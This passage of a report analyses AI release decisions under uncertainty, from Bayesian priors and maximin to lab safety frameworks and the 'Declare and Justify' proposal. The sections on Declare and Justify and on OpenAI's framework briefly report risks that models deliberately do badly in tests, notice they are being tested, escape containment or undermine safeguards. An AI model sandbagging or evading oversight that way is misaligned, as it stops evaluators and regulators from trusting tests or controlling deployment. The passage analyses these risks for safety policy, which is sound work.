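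A Bayesian analysis can therefore look far more informative than its data. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) proved in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in large samples, a Bayesian's highest-probability range leaves out part of the identified set. Lab B's 95% range for u is 0 to 0.03, but its tests are equally consistent with any u from 0 to 1, so only the prior rules out values above 0.03. A reader who saw only the final range could easily mistake it for something the lab had measured.

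Some Bayesians favour using the data to find the range of possible values and the prior to weight the values within it. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) defends this approach because useful prior information would otherwise be wasted. That defence depends on the prior information being good, since no amount of testing will reveal a bad prior on u.

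### Kaur's release threshold

Where tests do bear on the question, a lab can calculate in advance how much evidence it needs. Kaur considers two hypotheses. Either the model is unsafe, with a harm rate of p, or it is acceptable, with a harm rate half as high. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

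L × (probability that it is unsafe) ≤ (probability that it is acceptable).

In other words, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. Test results multiply the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results if the model is unsafe divided by their probability if it is acceptable. So the lab should release the model when

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds).

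For a clean result on n prompts, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for n gives roughly

n = 2 × ln(L × prior odds)/p.

Kaur considers a regulator who judges a wrong release to be 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds, which gives a threshold of 0.01. The first row of the table shows Kaur's figures for this regulator, and the other rows apply the same formula to more optimistic regulators.

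| Prior probability that the model is unsafe | Threshold | Clean prompts needed if p is 1 in 100 | If p is 1 in 1,000 | If p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 478 | 4,813 | 48,156 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 2 | 21 | 201 |

The number of prompts the regulator needs depends much more on how rare the harm is than on how bad a wrong release would be. If p is a hundred times smaller, the regulator needs about a hundred times as many prompts. If a wrong release is ten times as bad, so that L is 1,000, the regulator needs only 50% more prompts, because L appears inside a logarithm.

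The prior can matter even more. A regulator who starts 99% confident that the model is acceptable needs 201 clean prompts, while an undecided one needs 92,097. Almost all of the confident regulator's assurance comes from the prior, so two regulators could apply the formula correctly and demand very different amounts of testing. Kaur proposes that labs publish L and the prior odds alongside their results, which would at least let readers see how much each contributed to the conclusion.

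The number of clean prompts needed also depends on which rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unsafe one instead of half, the two hypotheses would be easier to tell apart, and the undecided regulator would need 509 clean prompts at a p of 1 in 100.

These calculations assume that real use resembles the tests. For a hypothesis about untested traffic, any result from these tests has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, so the lab can release the model only if its prior odds already meet the threshold. Suppose the lab in the worked example thinks u is either 0 or 1. The loss is 4.045 from a wrong release and 0.955 from a needless delay, so L is about 4.2. The lab should release the assistant if it thinks the probability that u is 1 is at most 19.1%.

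### The dispute over credibility

Manski calls a strong belief without a credible foundation "incredible certitude". Dominitz and Manski apply the term to priors on missing data. In 1977 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that survey researchers use a prior to express their subjective judgement about how people who don't respond differ from those who do. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one prior over another, though using a prior seems more modest than assuming that the two groups are alike, because it admits uncertainty.

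Lab B's prior implies a strong claim that nobody at the lab has evidence for. The lab wanted only to express a mean of 0.01, and it picked a convenient distribution with that mean. But under this distribution, the chance that u is above 0.191 is less than one in a billion.

A lab can't easily avoid the charge by choosing a neutral prior, because there is more than one. A uniform prior on u puts 90% of the probability on harm rates above one in ten. A lab that finds this odd might instead spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a u between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. If the lowest rate it allows is one in a million, the mean of u is 0.072 and the expected net benefit is 0.59. The lab deploys with this prior and holds with the uniform one, although both are meant to represent ignorance. The second prior also requires the lab to choose a lowest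 rate above zero, because otherwise the probabilities wouldn't add up to one.

Another candidate is a prior that favours simple hypotheses. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used one in 2007 to define intelligence as average performance across all possible environments, weighted towards simpler ones. Dominitz and Manski reply that people disagree about what counts as simple, and that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

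Bayesians can answer that bounds are assumptions too. A lab that caps u at 0.01 in effect gives every higher value zero probability, which is a stronger claim than Lab B's one in a billion. Dominitz and Manski describe the state space as a subjective starting point for decision theory, though they believe science can provide a partly objective basis for it.

Limits of this kind can also turn out to be wrong. In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) used 14 randomised trials of job-training programmes to bound the effect of a similar programme on young people in Germany. As in the earlier example of a policy tried abroad, they limited how much the effect could differ between populations, using a limit from earlier work. Under that limit, the estimates contradicted each other, so no value of the effect was possible. They had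 to make the limit ten times looser to get any bounds.

The Bayesian answer is convincing for a cap of 0.01 but not for the full range from 0 to 1, because a rate lies in that range by definition. A lab that uses the full range has assumed nothing about u, but it still needs a rule for choosing. Under minimax regret, its answer is determined by the extremes, u = 0 and u = 1. Many people would find that no more credible than a rough prior.

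The charge of incredible certitude is also less serious when the decision depends on only one feature of the lab's prior. To justify deployment, the lab has to defend the claim that the mean of u is below 0.191, but not an exact mean or the shape of the distribution.

### Using a set of priors

A lab that can't defend a single prior may still be able to defend a set of priors. It can then use the robust Bayes rule, which chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

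Giacomini and Kitagawa use a single prior for whatever the data can revise and allow every possible prior for the rest. They report the lowest and highest probability of a conclusion under these priors. For example, if the lowest probability that a policy works is 60%, the probability is at least 60% whichever of these priors the reader prefers. When they applied this method to a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy, all their 90% ranges included zero. Conventional Bayesian studies of such models often report clearer effects, and Giacomini and Kitagawa conclude that some of those studies' results come largely from a prior that the data could never revise.

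If a lab allows every prior on u, however, the expected net benefit in the worked example could be anything from −4.045 to 0.955, which is the full identified set the lab started with. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that researchers usually know enough to rule out some priors but not enough to settle on one, and propose methods for these cases.

Suppose the lab's experts agree only that the mean of u is between 0.05 and 0.4. The expected net benefit then ranges from 0.705 to −1.045. If the lab judges each option by its worst expected value, it should hold, because any release could have a negative expected value and holding can't.

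The lab could instead minimise its largest possible regret, which is the gap between what it achieves and what it would achieve if it knew which mean was right. If it releases the assistant to a share d of its users, its regret is 0.705 × (1 − d) if the mean is 0.05 and 1.045 × d if the mean is 0.4. The two are equal when d is 0.705/1.75, so the lab should release the assistant to about 40% of its users. If it can only deploy to everyone or hold, it should hold.

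The answer changes if the lab measures regret against someone who knows u itself, as Aradillas Fernández and colleagues do. If the priors can have any shape, the best share is then 19.1%, the same as if the experts had told the lab nothing. This is because the experts haven't ruled out the least favourable prior for minimax regret, which has a mean of 0.191. A lab that reports a robust Bayes answer therefore needs to state which kind of regret it used.

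Robust Bayes also loses the consistency over time that makes a single prior attractive. In a small example in the style of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, a system's net benefit in tests is either 0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability, and its net benefit in use may differ from this by up to 1 in either direction. The lab will run one evaluation, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the lab plans ahead to minimise its worst expected regret, one of its best plans is to release the system to 87% of users after a positive result and 13% after a negative one. Once the lab has the result, the same criterion gives 75% and 25% respectively. Switching to these shares would raise the lab's worst expected regret, as calculated before the evaluation, from 0.375 to 0.49.

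Christensen and colleagues propose a version that is easier to apply when the bounds come from noisy data. The lab draws many plausible values of the quantities its tests can measure, finds each option's largest regret for each draw, and chooses the option whose largest regret is lowest on average. The lab needs no prior on u, and its prior on the tested quantities stops mattering in large samples.

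Their method can give a different answer from treating the estimated bounds as exact, and it did for some of the groups in the job-training example. There, the lower bound is the highest of 14 limits, each based on a noisy estimate. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the estimated bounds are often too narrow. Averaging over many draws accounts for this uncertainty.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

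Safety engineers have a similar method for software in nuclear plants and vehicles, where failures are so rare that an assessor may have none to study. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that such an assessor can't justify any particular shape for a prior, but may be able to justify a few facts about it. In 2011, Bishop and colleagues introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only those facts and then uses the prior that fits them and gives the worst result. Strigini, Zhao and others have since extended it to many kinds of safety claim.

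*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the common claim that software will handle its next m tasks without failing. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program fails at most once in 10,000 tasks and has no opinion about the other 10%. The program then completes 10,000 tasks without a failure. By the paper's formula, the assessor can claim only a 36% chance that it will complete the next 10,000 without a failure.

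The prior behind this answer puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate the assessor's confidence allows, and the other 10% on a rate of about 1.7 in 10,000. Putting that 10% on a much higher rate would weaken the claim less, because the clean test record would make such a rate very improbable. The worst prior therefore concentrates on rates low enough that a clean record is still plausible, but high enough to cause failures later.

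Salako and Muhammad stress that no prior is conservative for every purpose. The worst prior for predicting the next 10,000 tasks isn't the worst one for claiming that the failure rate is below some limit, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim. The more the assessor specifies about the prior, the closer the answer gets to the ordinary Bayesian one. The results also depend on failures being independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

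Caution of this kind can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares methods for calculating how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer than 8.72 deaths per billion miles, if 43 people died along the way. Every method required an impractical number of miles, and the conservative one required 10 to 20 times as many as the others. But strong prior evidence can reduce the testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that if developers already have relatively high confidence in a vehicle, the conservative method could bring the testing down to a feasible amount.

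Like Kaur's threshold, conservative Bayesian inference normally assumes that the tests resemble real use. But a lab can apply its central idea to u by stating one fact about its prior and assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose the lab in the worked example is 95% confident that u is at most 0.01. The worst prior consistent with this puts 95% of the probability on 0.01 and 5% on 1. The mean of u is then 0.0595 and the expected net benefit is 0.66, so the lab should deploy. With only 80% confidence, the expected net benefit would be −0.085 and the lab should hold. The lab breaks even at about 82% confidence. It can therefore justify deployment without a full prior or a firm ceiling on u, but it has to persuade others that its confidence comes from evidence about untested traffic.

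## Choosing by the worst case

A lab may be unable to defend any probability for u, even a rough probability that u is below some ceiling. The maximin rule doesn't require one, because it compares options only by their worst outcomes. In the worked example, holding gives 0 whatever u is. Deploying to everyone gives −4.045 in the worst case, when u is 1, and releasing to a share d of users gives d times that, so a lab following the rule holds.

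When holding is worth 0 in every state, a maximin lab holds whenever v_L is negative, however large the possible gain v_U is. The lab deployed the assistant for office work under minimax regret, but under maximin it would hold, giving up a possible gain of 0.951 to avoid a possible loss of 0.049. It would release the assistant for all uses only if it could rule out every u above the break-even value of 0.191.

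### The case for a guarantee

In return, the lab can guarantee that, if its bounds are right, it will never release a system that does more harm than good. This guarantee doesn't require an estimate of u, which a critic could dispute. Abraham Wald came to the rule because he had doubts about priors, as Manski recounts in *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019). In 1950 Wald called it "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" for an experimenter who has no prior.

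*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gives axioms for this kind of caution. It starts from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg posed in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A.

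No single probability explains this. Someone who thought black less likely than red in urn B should have preferred a bet on red in urn B to either bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider several priors for urn B and value each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If their priors for black range from 40% to 60%, they value either bet on urn B at $40 and either bet on urn A at $50.

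Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions chooses in this way. Three of the conditions are standard, such as ranking all options consistently. The other two are more distinctive:

- *Certainty-independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, provided C is worth the same in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: someone who is indifferent between two options likes a coin flip between them at least as much as either one.

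The second condition makes sense for urn B because flipping a coin to decide whether to bet on black or red wins half the time, whatever the urn contains.

The first, certainty-independence, is a weaker version of the independence condition that maximin violates. In the earlier example, the lab reversed its preference because withdrawing the existing model did well in the state where deploying did badly. Certainty-independence doesn't cover that case, because an option worth the same in every state can't offset a loss in one of them.

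But the axioms don't determine which priors belong in the set. A Bayesian with a single prior satisfies all five. So does a lab whose priors all give u a mean of at most 0.1, and that lab would deploy because its lowest expected net benefit would be 0.455. The lab in the worked example holds because its set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to u = 1. The theorem supports guarding against the worst prior in a set, as robust Bayes does, but a lab needs a separate reason to include such an extreme prior.

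### Precaution against catastrophe

One possible reason is that the worst outcome is too terrible to risk. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, reviews this argument for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. It goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited special situations with three features:

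- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in a way that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions. Suppose one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and another will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the extra $50 hardly seems worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be credible.

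The worked example fits these conditions poorly. The lab has no reliable probabilities, but if it holds the assistant back, it could lose a benefit of 0.955 per session, nearly the assistant's whole value. A net loss of 4.045 per session would make the assistant a very bad product, but not a catastrophe. A better fit would be a new model that is only slightly more useful than the one it would replace but might help someone build a biological weapon.

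The lab's worst case may also fail Gardiner's credibility condition, because it requires every untested session to do harm, which few people would consider realistic. If the lab thought u could credibly reach 0.3 at most, v_L would be −0.545 and the lab would still hold. If the credible range ended at 0.15, it would deploy. The decision would then depend on how high the lab thinks u could credibly go, a judgement similar to the one a Bayesian makes about a prior.

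Economists objected to Rawls's use of maximin, arguing that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chooser has probabilities to weigh. The objection would succeed against a regulator who knew that the chance of disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05% and still accepted any sacrifice to avoid it, but it fails when nobody can give a range.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that such cases exist, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein answers that an observer could infer probabilities from a dog's choices too, but they wouldn't show how likely the danger is. He concedes, though, that regulators are seldom completely ignorant of the probabilities and usually know at least a rough range.

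The argument's past uses are a more practical reason for caution. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops, and Jon Elster had applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

### Why test results don't matter

Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that the maximin rule was "ultrapessimistic", because in some problems even a very large and relevant experiment would not change the decision. Manski points out that this happens with ordinary randomised trials. A maximin planner ignores the trial, while a planner who minimises maximum regret usually makes almost the same choices as one who picks the treatment with the better average result.

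Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a general version of Savage's complaint. In states where v is zero or negative, no decision rule can do better than holding, so no rule can have a worst expected result above 0. A lab that ignores its data and always holds gets exactly 0, the best worst case possible. The proof also works when holding has downsides, as long as its worst result occurs in a state where holding is the right choice.

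This happens even when the tests match real use perfectly. Suppose the lab's estimate of net benefit has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the lab considers deploying only if the estimate is above 1, five standard deviations above zero. A slightly harmful system could still pass by luck. In the worst state, the expected loss is about four billionths of the value of a session. Under the maximin rule, the lab should still never deploy, because any expected loss, however small, is worse than the 0 it gets by not deploying.

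Even if a defender of the worst-case rule rounded such tiny losses to zero, the possible loss on untested traffic would stay large. Suppose the lab in the worked example ran unlimited tests and saw no harm. Net benefit would then lie between −4 and 1, so the worst case would rise only from −4.045 to −4. The lab would hold whatever the tests showed, so it would have no reason to pay for them.

The lab could still respond to other evidence. If it found that untested traffic made up less than about 1.9% of use, instead of 10%, deploying would be worthwhile even if every untested session did harm. Savage's complaint is therefore strongest against a lab that worries about a system passing its tests by luck. The complaint is weaker where the tests provide no evidence about u, because a Bayesian's opinion of u might not change after those tests either. But a Bayesian who was inclined to deploy would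 decide against it if the tests went badly enough.

Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that someone with a set of priors is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, partly because new information can widen the range of probabilities. That may justify ignoring a particular test result, but not every possible one. Statisticians have also argued over whether minimax regret has the same fault. Montiel Olea and colleagues think that in realistic problems the concern is greater for maximin.

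### Which option counts as safe

So far holding has been the baseline, worth 0 in every state. The choice of baseline doesn't affect minimax regret, because regret compares options within the same state. But maximin compares outcomes from different states, so a lab using it has to consider how bad things could get if it held.

Suppose some people who can't use the assistant would turn to something more dangerous, and that the resulting harm per session could be anywhere from zero to some maximum. Deploying would prevent this harm, which is unrelated to u. Manski shows that a maximin planner then picks the option with the higher lower bound and never divides the population between the two. The table compares this with minimax regret.

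| Largest possible cost of holding | Worst case if the lab holds | Worst case if it deploys | Maximin choice | Share released under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.045 | Hold | 19.1% |
| 4 | −4 | −4.045 | Hold | 55.1% |
| 4.1 | −4.1 | −4.045 | Deploy to everyone | 55.5% |
| 5 | −5 | −4.045 | Deploy to everyone | 59.6% |

When the possible loss from holding rises from 4 to 4.1, the minimax-regret share barely changes, but the maximin lab switches from releasing the assistant to nobody to releasing it to everybody. A lab that wanted to deploy could use maximin to justify it by imagining a slightly worse consequence of holding.

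The loss counts in favour of deployment only if deployment would prevent it. If a rival's dangerous product would cause a loss of up to 5 per session whether or not the lab deployed, the worst cases would be −5 for holding and −9.045 for deploying, so the lab would hold. If there were no limit to how bad either option could be, Montiel Olea and colleagues note that every decision rule would typically be optimal under maximin, so the lab would get no guidance.

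In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein makes a similar objection to precaution in general. Every option carries risks, so a regulator who tried to guard against all of them would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing.

### When to use maximin in regulation

A regulator can also delay a system while gathering more information. Until 2023, official guidance for US regulators suggested considering this when data were lacking, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein notes that these costs are hard to calculate because the regulator lacks the information it is waiting for. A lab's delay can be dangerous if its existing model has a serious flaw that the new one fixes. It is also pointless if the lab spends the time running more of the same tests.

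Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but listed four situations in which it is attractive. In the first two, the worst cases are likely enough or bad enough that ordinary cost–benefit analysis could justify preventing them. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. In the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities. The fourth is the real test of the rule, because a regulator who maximised expected value might well make the same decision in the first three.

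For that situation, Sunstein later proposed comparing the options' best cases as well as their worst. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and choosing the cautious option doesn't mean an extremely large loss. Suppose allowing a new technology could produce net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A maximin regulator would ban it, but Sunstein thinks a regulator who could tolerate that loss might reasonably allow it.

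When the only choices are to deploy or hold, this comparison gives the same answer as minimax regret if the regulator weights the difference between the best cases and the difference between the worst cases equally. The lab would again deploy the assistant for office work but not for open-ended conversation. Sunstein doesn't fix the weights, but would favour more caution where the difference between the worst cases is a matter of life and death. Tetenov's weight k serves a similar purpose.

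Sunstein also considers a society that faces many hazards. Some could be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities, while others would be very bad and have a known probability of up to 90%. If the society followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the harms it could confidently expect. A lab with a limited safety budget could make the same mistake.

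### "Declare and Justify"

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a rule for AI regulation that resembles maximin. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. Evaluators usually begin by listing ways that a system could cause serious harm. They then design *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the system to do them. If it can't, they conclude that it is probably safe to deploy. That conclusion rests on three assumptions:

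- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm.
- A system that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have brought out the system's abilities as fully as the threat requires.

Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for instance that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them.

Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and their reasons for believing them, and outside experts would review both. Regulators could halt development, and some deployments, if evaluations showed a high enough probability of danger or if a developer failed to list its assumptions or justify them adequately. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with "very high probability".

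An evaluation can prove that a system has an ability, but a clean result is not enough to prove that it lacks one, because the evaluators may have failed to find it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a better set-up, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

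Like maximin, the proposal gives no weight to how useful a system might be, but it tolerates a little more doubt. Suppose the lab in the worked example assumes that u is at most 0.01. A maximin lab would hold the assistant back if it thought u could possibly be 1. Barnett and Thiergart don't say how high "very high probability" is, but if it means 99%, a lab that was 99% confident that u is at most 0.01 could release the assistant.

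That is still stricter than expected value requires here. As the previous section showed, a lab that assumed u was 1 whenever its ceiling failed would need only about 82% confidence to deploy. But the two standards are much closer for more serious harms. If each harm cancelled the value of 500 sessions instead of 50, the lab would need 99.9% confidence.

In other respects the proposal is stricter than maximin. It can bar a lab from developing a system as well as releasing it, because someone could steal a dangerous model or the model could escape containment. It also makes no allowance for losses from stopping. If holding could lead to losses of up to 5 per session, a maximin lab would deploy, but under the proposal a lab that couldn't justify its assumptions would still have to stop.

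It is unclear whether any system would pass. Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well. They are most hopeful about evaluating the risk of people misusing existing models, because evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators might do this by testing versions without safety training, which attackers can't obtain. But Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short even here, and evaluators would lose this advantage if the model leaked.

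Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. Such a system could find a method no human had thought of, or deliberately do badly in a test. Deliberate failure has become a more serious worry since 2024, because models now often suspect they are being tested. Barnett and Thiergart also think nobody can yet show that warning signs will come before dangerous abilities in future models.

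If reviewers applied the rule strictly, developers of the most advanced systems would probably have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart accept this because they want development to halt when its safety case depends on unjustified assumptions. To show that halting is a mistake, a critic would have to argue that it is worse than the risk it avoids. Under the proposal, reviewers don't have to make that comparison.

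The objection is weaker for less dangerous systems. The lab in the worked example would mainly have to justify two claims, that 90% of real use resembles its tests and that u is below 0.191. It could look for support in usage records and past incidents, and if it failed the review, it would learn which claim needed better evidence. The proposal also doesn't define what counts as an adequate justification, so reviewers could let almost any system pass by accepting poor evidence.

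## Safety thresholds and safety cases used by labs and regulators

The largest AI labs have written rules for deciding when to release a model. As under "Declare and Justify", a developer has to explain why it thinks a dangerous model is safe enough, but under these rules it usually judges its own explanation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists what many of the labs' rules share. Labs typically promise to stop developing a model if it gains a dangerous ability before they have safeguards ready, and to test in ways that don't underestimate what a model can do.

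The rules cover only the most severe harms. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The assistant in the worked example causes no harm that severe, so these rules would not stop the lab from deploying it, even though its net benefit could be as low as −4.045 per session. From here on, we assume that its harms are severe enough for the rules to apply, with all the numbers unchanged, to show how the rules work when the range is wide.

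### OpenAI: two questions with opposite defaults

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the *High* level if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

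To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign of danger. If the model scores below that mark, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may order a deeper study. Or it may conclude from the low scores alone that the model has not reached the High threshold, and recommend no further action.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof reverses, and OpenAI's committee can recommend deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards are good enough. If it is unsure, it can request more evaluation, stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment. The company's leadership then makes the final decision.

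OpenAI tries to bring out a model's full abilities by testing a version that rarely refuses and giving it the best available tools, but it treats the result as a lower bound on what people could get the model to do. That is the right way to read such a test, but it means that a result below a capability threshold doesn't show that the model itself is below it. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty but doesn't say how much allowance it makes. It is a little more specific about models that deliberately do badly in tests, where one possible response is to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

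OpenAI sets thresholds only where it can measure abilities that closely track the potential for harm. It puts other dangers, such as a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, in a separate research category, partly because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. A harm may therefore have no threshold because tests can barely bound it.

The safeguards decision looks like maximin, because the committee asks whether the risk is small enough and doesn't weigh it against the model's benefits. But the committee only has to be confident, not certain, which leaves room for judgements of probability that maximin excludes. A committee that knew only that u was between 0 and 1 could hardly be confident, so it would presumably hold the assistant back or restrict its use. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for leaving it very unclear how much assurance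 about misuse would be enough.

### Anthropic: weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic's first policy was stricter as written. It committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that general commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, if a model could substantially help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, it recommends that the developer make a strong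 argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard, but says it can't promise to follow all its recommendations regardless of what others do.

It does promise to publish a *risk report* every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

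Of the labs' rules, this comes closest to the Bayesian one, since a large benefit can outweigh a small chance of harm. But Anthropic doesn't have to state a prior or put a value on the benefits or the harms. In the worked example, concluding that the benefits justify the risk means believing that the mean of u is below 0.191. A lab could conclude this without writing down a number, and an outsider couldn't tell whether it believed the mean was 0.01 or 0.19. It would help if labs published their prior odds and how bad they consider each of the two errors relative to the other, as Kaur proposes.

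Anthropic sets no general default for what to do when evidence is inconclusive. It makes an exception for a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The same evidence could therefore lead to delay when Anthropic is ahead and to release when it isn't.

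Anthropic's policy no longer requires a fixed safety margin. The original version included a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how big the buffer should be. That is a fair objection to choosing a factor of six, but the immaturity of the tests is also the best reason to keep some buffer.

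### The European code and Google DeepMind

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic (large-scale) risks are acceptable. In making that determination, they must include a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around.

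The default is to stop, and the developer has the burden of proof. But the developer proposes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides how big the margin should be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately sets out how the company assesses systemic risks under the EU's law and a similar one in California. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

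A margin is a linking assumption in another form. Suppose the lab in the worked example has to assume that the harm rate in use could be ten times the rate in tests. The overall rate would then be at most 0.01, below the break-even rate of 0.02, and the lab could deploy. This margin covers any harm rate in untested traffic, u, up to 0.091. A margin of 20 would cover any u up to the turning point of 0.191. But if u could be 1, the overall rate could be about 101 times the tested rate. To choose a margin, the lab therefore has to judge how high u could plausibly be, which the tests did not establish.

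Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, works more like OpenAI's. The company defines "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches one, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The early warning provides a margin against abilities that are growing quickly, but not against uses that nobody tested. Google DeepMind has also said that whether it follows its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

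| Rule | Default if the evidence is inconclusive | Margin for untested harm | Closest decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, has the model crossed a threshold? | May treat it as not crossed, or study further | Some allowance, size not stated | Hypothesis test |
| OpenAI, are the safeguards sufficient? | Don't deploy yet | None of fixed size | Maximin, with confidence in place of certainty |
| Anthropic | None, except when it has a clear lead | None of fixed size | Bayesian, without a stated prior |
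| EU code | Don't proceed | Required, but the developer sets the size | Maximin over a range that the margin defines |

### When rivals' models count

The EU code's acceptance step concerns risks from the developer's own model, but OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for the argument that a model adds little danger if similar models are already available.

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Under the last condition, OpenAI's safeguards could fall to just above the other developer's, but no further.

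Anthropic calls this kind of argument *marginal risk analysis*. If Anthropic relies partly on such an argument while the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

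Both companies are in effect changing the value of holding. If a rival's product has exactly the same benefits and harms, its existence makes the decision less important but doesn't make deployment more attractive. Suppose 90% of the users who can't have the lab's assistant would switch to such a product. Deploying the assistant would then make only a tenth of the difference it made before, so the bounds on net benefit would shrink to −0.4045 and 0.0955, and the largest regret from full deployment would fall from 4.045 to about 0.4. But the range would still include zero, the break-even u would still be 0.191, and the minimax-regret choice would still be to release to 19.1% of users.

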